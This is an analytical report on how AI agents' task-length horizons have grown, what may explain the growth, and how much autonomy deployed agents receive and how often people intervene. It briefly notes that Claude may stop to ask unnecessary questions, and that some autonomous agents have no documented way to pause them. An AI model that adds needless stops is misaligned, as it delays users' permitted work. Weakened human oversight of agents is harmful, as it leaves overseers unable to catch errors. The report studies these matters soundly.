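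Some outside evidence supports the index's ranking of models. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agents' results from many benchmarks, includes a simpler ability scale fitted to individual tasks. The scale's ranking of 74 models has a correlation of 0.84 with the index's, and the agreement is about the same for programming and mathematics alone. But a correlation between rankings doesn't measure the distances between models, so it can't be used to check the growth rate.

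### The same method on other tasks

Horizons also grew roughly exponentially when Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The horizons of six models from late 2023 to the end of 2024 doubled faster on this benchmark, about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

The 70-day figure is probably too short because of how the benchmark's task lengths were estimated. Annotators had sorted the problems into time ranges by how long they judged each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR turned each range into a single number and had people attempt six of the problems. Four problems in the "under 15 minutes" range, which METR had counted as 3.9 minutes, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times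 the estimate. The other two, in the one-to-four-hour range, took between two and three hours, close to the estimate of two hours.

Underestimating the short tasks lowers the horizons of weak models, which succeed mainly on those tasks, much more than those of strong ones:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
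| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From GPT-4 to o1, the SWE-bench horizon doubled 5.4 times in 395 days, or once every 73 days. Multiplying GPT-4's horizon by 8.4 to match the timed attempts, and leaving o1's unchanged, reduces this to 2.4 doublings, or one every 167 days. That is close to the 174 days for the same two models in TH1. The correction is rough because it rests on four timed problems and a proper refit would also change o1's horizon, so the match is partly luck. But errors in the human times are large enough to explain the whole difference between the two sets of tasks.

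METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, extended the comparison beyond software. They combined published scores for nine benchmarks with measured or estimated times that humans need for the tasks, and ran almost no new tests. Where a benchmark reported only one overall score for each model, they assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%.

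| Kind of task | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differed widely. In 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months becomes 32 times as long, while one that doubles every 20 months only doubles. On computer use, models were about two years behind their results on the intellectual tasks. Poor tools may explain part of this lag. The paper that introduced OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

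Epoch AI points out that models can quickly find information in long texts that most people would need days to read, while the best systems of 2025 still failed more than half of the OSWorld tasks, which take a person about two minutes. A statement such as "AI can do one-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

The data behind the cross-domain trends are weak. For one mathematics contest, Kwa estimated the time for each question from the length of the exam and an assumption that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Some horizons are longer than any task in the benchmark. The results also cover little of the period before 2024. The public results for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, begin with Claude 3 Haiku, which came out in March 2024.

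The choice of benchmarks probably favours fast growth too. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark when they expect models to start making progress on it, and tests that are cheap to run and score are easy to train for. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field. Benchmarks would exaggerate the growth only if this gap widened over time, and METR does not know whether it widens or stays constant.

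### Less tidy tasks

Real work often has vague goals, no quick way to check an answer, and other people whose actions change the situation. To see whether such features slow progress, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 of them and counted how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. The average "messiness" score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

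Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every query about it carried a penalty. Agents also tended to guess when they could have looked something up. On one task, the instructions pointed to a file that documented a programming interface, but the agents usually invented commands and opened the file only after getting an error.

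On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the beginning of 2023 to the newest models in the study, in both the messier and the tidier half of the task set. This is the best available evidence that the growth of 2023 and 2024 was not confined to tidy problems. Even the messier tasks were only mildly messy, though, and the comparison cannot be extended to earlier years because older models failed nearly every task longer than a minute.

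An automatic score can show whether code passes its tests, but a colleague would also care whether it is documented, readable and fit to use. In later work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. This lowers the estimate of how well agents perform, but showing that they improved more slowly would require human judgements of models from several years.

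METR's study of its own code repository had human judges, but only three models, all from 2024. The maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's, from 0 for a solution that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept as it stood:

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
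| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes each, yet the models' average scores on them ranged from 0 to 1. The contractors were slower than the maintainers partly because they didn't know the tools the repository used. The models didn't have this problem, but they handled the wider context of the code poorly. Kwa and colleagues also found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, so even a successful agent would save them little time on a five-minute fix.

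Maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on these issues. If that were true of all METR's tasks, o1's horizon of 39 minutes would be about 2 to 8 minutes of a maintainer's time. The doubling time would be the same, but models would reach any given horizon, measured in maintainers' time, later. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so at 212 days per doubling the delay would be between 1.3 and 2.4 years. The real delay is probably shorter for METR's usual tasks, because their designers tried to make them need little background knowledge.

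### Where human time predicts little

For some work, the length of a task has little effect on whether a model succeeds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If videos in the two groups typically last one minute and 45 minutes, METR's formula gives a β of about 0.2 and a horizon of about 27 hours. A model with twice the odds of answering each question correctly would have a horizon of about 35 days, although its score on the longer videos would rise only from 67% to 81%. METR concluded that a percentage score is more informative here.

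Irrelevant footage might have explained why video length had little effect on success, since a question about a one-hour video may concern only a few seconds of it. METR tested this on a benchmark of 3,000 questions that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by only about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the result was consistent with no fall. METR suspects that longer videos do not require more steps of reasoning, whereas longer programming tasks usually do. A person who can skip through a video may not need much longer either, so video length is also a poor measure of how long the task takes a person.

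Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to how much a job paid. Even the time a task takes people can become less predictive of success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models did only slightly worse on the questions that take people longest, so their time horizons were estimated from a very weak relationship between human time and model success.

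There is evidence of the same problem beyond video questions, in ordinary jobs. According to Nguyen and Fithian, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour market tasks, found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work. This limits METR's method more seriously than a shorter horizon would. If human time is a poor predictor of success, horizons and their doubling times are a bad way to measure AI's progress at this work, even though that progress may still be fast.

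### What METR's plot leaves open

Much of the published criticism is about whether METR's tasks represent real work, whether one number can describe a model's ability, and whether human time means the same thing on different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to each of these questions is yes. Their results therefore support METR's plot as a summary of performance on METR's tasks, but do not show how far it applies to other tasks.

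In the widely read *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), shash42 pointed out that frontier models' time horizons had been between one and four hours that year, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. shash42 argued that this was far too few to support conclusions about when transformative AI will arrive or whether American models are ahead of Chinese ones.

METR's fitted curve also uses the results on shorter and longer tasks, so a horizon of two hours does not depend on those 14 tasks alone. But the other results make the estimate more reliable only if the curve has the right shape, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that it can be wrong over part of the range. The following month, METR (2026) published its enlarged task set. The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 but hardly changed the long-run doubling time, so the objection applies more to recent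 growth rates than to the long-run trend. It matters less for 2020 to 2024, when no model METR tested had a horizon above an hour.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors they had timed, using the same method as for the models. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they could earn more. GPT-5's horizon in TH1 is longer, at over two hours, but because so many of the contractors gave up early, this does not show that GPT-5 could do more than a skilled person who was determined to finish.

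## What could have made task length grow this way

A growth curve drawn through a few models is more credible if something explains its shape. The main candidates are small gains in reliability that add up over long tasks, exponential growth in the computing power used for training, and new methods such as tool use and training for reasoning.

### Small gains in reliability

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then *pⁿ*. Setting this to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the number of steps at which the agent has an even chance:

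*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success per step | Steps with an even chance of completion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Once failures are rare, halving the failure rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the failure rate, but a test of single steps would show it as a gain of half a percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress appear to slow while task length keeps doubling.

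The horizon grows exponentially only if the failure rate falls by the same percentage in each period, and compounding doesn't explain why it would. If the failure rate instead fell by a fixed number of percentage points each year, it would reach zero on a definite date and the horizon would follow a hyperbola, which fits the models of 2020 to 2024 badly.

### The half-life model and its tests

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, but counted minutes of human time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

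*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

On this model, the March 2023 GPT-4, with its TH1 horizon of 5.4 minutes, has an 88% chance of getting through each minute of human work, while o1, with a horizon of 41 minutes, has a 98.3% chance. Raising the chance of getting through each minute by about ten percentage points therefore makes the horizon almost eight times as long.

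The model also predicts the 80% horizon. Setting 2^(−*t*/*h*) to 0.8 gives

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32*h*

METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to his predicted ratio of 0.32, given the noise. But the ratio was about 0.19 for the first GPT-4 and 0.15 for o1, and METR's usual range of a sixth to a quarter is also below 0.32. Noise in the recorded human times lowers 80% horizons and may explain part of this gap.

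The predictions differ more on long tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life model gives a 0.4% chance of success on an eight-hour task, compared with 11% on METR's success curve. People also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate allows. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

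In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter *k*:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model, and when it is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at 0.15 times the 50% horizon, the same ratio as for o1.

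METR tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's own. The two curves differ most at very high success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

The failure rate across a whole set of tasks can also fall with task length even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 4 hours, with a constant failure rate within each group. Overall success falls from 100% to 43% as task length rises from zero to one hour, but only from 43% to 35% over the next hour, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier group. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

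Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success curve like METR's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. The paper also used repeated runs of the same tasks, which show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If every task of some length has a 50% chance of success, two runs of a task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Estimates of *k* can then allow for these differences in difficulty.

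Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. The rate seemed to rise for the five models in TH1 with horizons of at least 100 minutes. In TH1.1 it seemed to rise for nine of the ten such models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with human timings.

Even this analysis assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption on chains of arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. The results show that a model's failure rate on the same step can depend on the length of the whole task,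 although these were not agent tasks.

### Errors that lead to further errors

Sinha and colleagues found another reason why the failure rate isn't constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and told them at each turn which word's number to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of still having the correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns. An agent with constant 99% accuracy would take 69 turns to fall below 50%.

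Researchers tested whether a model's past errors lead to new ones by editing the record of its earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Much larger models handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly, but past errors still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

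In METR's comparison of failed runs, actual agents had also become less prone to repeating their mistakes. These are all the causes that Kwa and colleagues recorded:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Made a reasoning or arithmetic mistake | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
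| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The totals don't reflect o1's lower failure rate. On HCAST, GPT-4 failed about 70% of the time and o1 about 46%. If the sampled runs were typical, repeated actions caused about 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 3% of o1's to fail, while all other causes together made about 43% of each model's attempts fail. On this rough calculation, less repetition could account for the whole improvement. But the samples are small, and a run that avoids one kind of failure may still end in another.

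An agent that can recover from its mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If it gets 99% of steps right and corrects half its mistakes in time, its effective success rate is 99.5% per step, which doubles the number of steps it can complete. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, it can complete ten times as many steps as it could without corrections.

Part of o1's improvement may have come from its special scaffold, which compared several possible actions at each step and so could itself have prevented repetition. But better scaffolding can't explain most of the growth since 2023, because METR used nearly the same basic scaffold for most of the other models, and they still became better at using the same tools.

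### More computing power and better algorithms

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that it grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year up to May 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At these rates, compute would have grown roughly 500 to 1,400 times over the four and a half years between GPT-3 and o1, while the horizon grew 277-fold.

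Developers also learned to get more out of each calculation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year, or 90-fold between GPT-3 and o1. Together with the growth in compute itself, this increased "effective compute" 11- to 13-fold a year, while horizons grew 3.3-fold a year on METR's long-run trend. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore went with a horizon about three times as long.

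The efficiency figures are much less certain than the compute figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate includes improvements made after initial training, and it measures how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached, not how fast the best models improve.

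Efficiency may not have grown smoothly either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured gains to two changes. The switch to the transformer, the design the GPT models use, happened before GPT-3 and accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which researchers worked out in 2022. The gains were also much smaller for models trained with little compute.

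Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the link between compute and horizons into a model. They start from a horizon that depends on training compute *C* and algorithmic efficiency *A*. If the dependence is a power law, then

*h* = constant × (*A* × *C*)^γ

and the growth rates (of the logarithms) obey

*g*ₕ = γ(*g*_A + *g*_C)

They then assume that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run, *g*_A becomes a fixed multiple *r* of the growth in experimental compute. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate *g*, this gives

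*g*ₕ = γ(1 + *r*)*g*

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon, lengthening its doubling time from seven months to fourteen. A forecast based on OpenAI's projections of its spending puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Two quantities that both grow exponentially are always related by a power law, even if neither affects the other, so the historical match is weak evidence of a cause. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in compute but use similar algorithms. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all the families and benchmarks explained 91% of the remaining variation, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest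 models. Most of these horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

The online essay *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* connects this explanation with compounding. It suggests that a long task draws on many different skills, and that a model fails when it meets one for which it has seen too little relevant data. If the failure rate follows a power law in the amount of data, and data grows exponentially, then the failure rate falls exponentially and the horizon rises exponentially. The failure rate would then fall steadily, as compounding requires, but the essay offers this theory as a best guess and has no direct measurements of how much relevant data each model saw.

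Steady growth in inputs cannot easily explain the uneven growth in METR's estimates. Developers train a much larger model only occasionally, which might explain the jump to GPT-4 and the flat year after it. The faster growth since 2024 is harder to explain, because Epoch AI's figures show no matching speed-up in the growth of training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew more slowly, by 2.5 times a year since 2024 compared with about 6 times in 2023. Those chips serve users as well as researchers, so the sales figures are not a direct test of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, but they don't support the idea that compute caused the speed-up.

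### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a better candidate for the speed-up. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. OpenAI used this method to teach o1 to reason at length before answering.

Reasoning can produce a sudden jump in how many steps a model completes. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary in one turn when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The comparison between V3 and R1 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1 also writes out far more intermediate work, and asking ordinary models to reason step by step helped them too.

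The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based only on o1's style of reasoning. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its capabilities index to April 2024, before o1-preview came out in September, and the one in METR's horizons to October. The April date may be too early, because a trend line fitted with one bend tends to bend before a sudden jump in the data. METR's horizons give stronger evidence that growth had picked up before o1. On the revised tasks, the horizon doubled 3.4 times between the November 2023 GPT-4 and o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not produce long reasoning before its answers, had already achieved 2.5 of those doublings by October 2024.

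A commenter in the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested that reinforcement learning might have improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programming without teaching it to reason at length. That would reconcile the dates, but the commenter was guessing from the model's performance rather than from knowledge of its training.

Reinforcement learning could also explain why growth sped up and why it might slow again. If reinforcement learning went from 1% of a developer's training compute to 50% in two years, while total compute grew fivefold a year, the compute spent on it would grow 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, its share could at most double, so the compute for reinforcement learning couldn't grow much faster than total compute for long. If horizons doubled every three and a half months during those two years instead of every seven, models would end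 up about two years ahead of the old trend and would stay ahead even after growth returned to its old rate.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The explanations lead to different expectations about the growth curve:

| Explanation | Expected growth in horizons |
|---|---|
| Compounding reliability | Depends on how the failure rate falls; exponential if it falls by a steady percentage |
| More compute, data and efficiency | A steady exponential that slows when growth in compute slows |
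| Tools and better scaffolds | A jump as each method arrives |
| Reinforcement learning with a growing share of compute | A few years of faster growth, then a return to the old rate at a higher level |

The results best fit an explanation in which rising compute and efficiency drove the long-run trend and reinforcement learning drove much of the faster growth from 2024 on. The speed-up was clearest in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Growth in training compute alone does not explain the speed-up, because its rate stayed about the same. A one-time jump in 2024 does not explain the later results either, because horizons kept growing faster than the old trend through 2025 and into 2026.

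The published evidence does not show how much each cause contributed. The new training, longer reasoning and use of more computing power per answer arrived at about the same time, and developers have not published enough to separate their effects.

The effect of reinforcement learning may be temporary, but it had not clearly worn off by late 2026. The essay on data and failure rates predicted that growth in horizons would slow "quite soon", as developers ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning faster than total compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the growth of its capabilities index since September 2024 as a straight line. A return to the old rate would bend that line. Continued fast growth would be harder to interpret, since reinforcement learning could still have room to expand or another method could have taken over.

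## How much freedom deployed agents are given and how often people step in

No consistent series of usage data covers 2020 to 2024, so nobody can fit a growth curve to how much autonomy agents were given or used in those years, as METR did for capability. There is only a patchy record of which agents developers released, when, and with what settings. The most detailed measurements of how people use agents come from Anthropic and start in the second half of 2025.

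### Records of deployed agents

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) catalogued 67 agents available at the end of 2024. They searched the web, academic papers and benchmark leaderboards for systems that could plan and carry out a loosely specified goal with little human help. For each agent, they filled in 33 fields, such as the underlying model, the tools and any safety tests. They also asked the developers for corrections, but only 36% replied.

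The oldest agents in the index date from early 2023, and about half of the 67 appeared in the second half of 2024. Fifty specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. The index doesn't record how much autonomy each agent had. It leaves out Auto-GPT, which Casper and colleagues classed as a development framework.

The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more depth. It includes 30 of 95 candidates. Each agent had to work at level 2 or above on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, make at least three tool calls on its own, and be able to change things in its environment. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. Finally, it had to attract wide public interest or come from a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or part of one of several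 groups of leading AI companies. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers did not test the agents.

Of the 30 agents, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Their autonomy depended heavily on the type of product:

| Type of agent | Number | Usual levels | How people are involved |
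|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | The agent carries out one set of actions, then waits for the next message |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | The agent carries out the whole task, with few chances to step in |
| Enterprise, during set-up | 13 | 1 to 2 | A person chooses what starts the agent and what it may do |
| Enterprise, once running | the same 13 | 3 to 5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent with nobody involved |

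A single product can span most of the scale. Claude Code counts as a chat agent, but its rating runs from level 1, when it only discusses a plan, to level 4, when it approves its own actions. The rating doesn't show how many people use each setting.

Command-line agents such as Claude Code required user approval before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents required it only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act on their own had none.

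According to the AI Agent Index website, only 4 of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose any agentic safety evaluations, which test the whole agent with its tools and not just the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues name four products with such disclosures: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The count covers only what developers publish, so they may have tested some of the other nine without disclosing it.

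### Why the index cannot show exponential growth

The first edition's release dates look like rapid growth, but the way the index selects agents would produce that pattern even if the release rate were constant. It leaves out systems that were obsolete by the end of 2024, and older systems have had more time to become obsolete. Suppose developers released 40 agents every half-year, and half of the older ones still in use disappeared in each half-year that followed:

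| Released in | Agents released | Still available at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 40 | 5 |
| Second half of 2023 | 40 | 10 |
| First half of 2024 | 40 | 20 |
| Second half of 2024 | 40 | 40 |

The numbers in the last column double every six months, even though the release rate is constant. The newest agents make up 53% of the survivors, close to the "approximately half" reported in the real index. Releases may well have sped up in reality, but the index can't show by how much. Counting products also gives a tool with a few hundred users the same weight as one with millions.

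The selection rules changed between the two editions, so comparing them doesn't help. For example, the drop from 67 listed agents to 30 in a year doesn't show that fewer agents existed.

The AI Agent Index website also states that autonomy levels are rising along with releases. This is plausible, since many of the enterprise agents are newer than the chat agents and run at higher levels. But the levels describe products as they stood at the end of 2025. ChatGPT, for example, came out in 2022 and gained its agentic features later, so its current level can't be used to infer how much freedom it had in 2022. Even a full history of levels could not show that growth was exponential, because the levels only rank autonomy and don't measure how much greater one level is than another.

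### How long Claude Code works without stopping

Anthropic's February 2026 study used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it is only one product. The API data covered thousands of customers but showed only isolated actions, so the researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

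These are the main results for Claude Code:

| Measure | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Median turn length | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
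| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The first row shows the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, so it describes very unusual work. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Anthropic attributes this stability to the many new users, who were less likely to give Claude much freedom.

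The rise in the longest turns was too short to show whether growth was linear or exponential. Halfway through a rise from 25 to 45 minutes, linear growth would give 35 minutes and exponential growth 33.5. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, and that the mix of sessions changed as the user base doubled between January and mid-February.

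Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much Claude does in each turn and who makes the decisions, using about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Prompts from people who knew the task's subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably the most autonomous part.

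### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, they have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

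These figures compare groups of users and do not show that individuals changed their habits. People who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten. Claude Code then asked before each action by default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may just reflect users finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

Claude also stopped to ask questions, more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic counts Claude's questions as a form of oversight, but notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at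 the wrong moments.

On the public API, people were less involved in harder work. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, though they exclude any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic cannot see.

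### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The closest independent comparison comes from Stanford. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the figures below cover only that product:

| Measure | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
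| Median turn length | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 4.5% |
| More frequent cause of a stop | Claude asks a question | The user interrupts |

Both datasets show mostly very short turns with a few long ones, but they differ on who stops the work. In SWE-chat, Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic found. The two studies may have counted questions differently, and their users differ, since SWE-chat's volunteers are early adopters working on public code. The claim that Claude limits its own autonomy more often than people limit it is therefore not well established.

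SWE-chat also shows that interruption rates miss much of the human correction, because users often object after the agent has acted. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify each message that followed an agent's work. In about 46% of these messages, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users objected in about half of all turns when interruptions are included.

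Users interrupted agents at a stable rate over the eight months of data, while agents wrote more of the code. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others, so agents that wrote nearly all the code were not necessarily unsupervised.

Companies that build agents for other kinds of work often limit how much the agents do before a person steps in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agents that were in use or in pilot projects between April and November 2025. It reports that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The teams said they gave up some capability in exchange for control because making agents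 reliable was their biggest problem. Many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks and events, so the 68% figure may not hold for agents in general.

Another approach is to look at the tools people install. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, analysed 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. The rest of the usage was of tools that only read or analyse information. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

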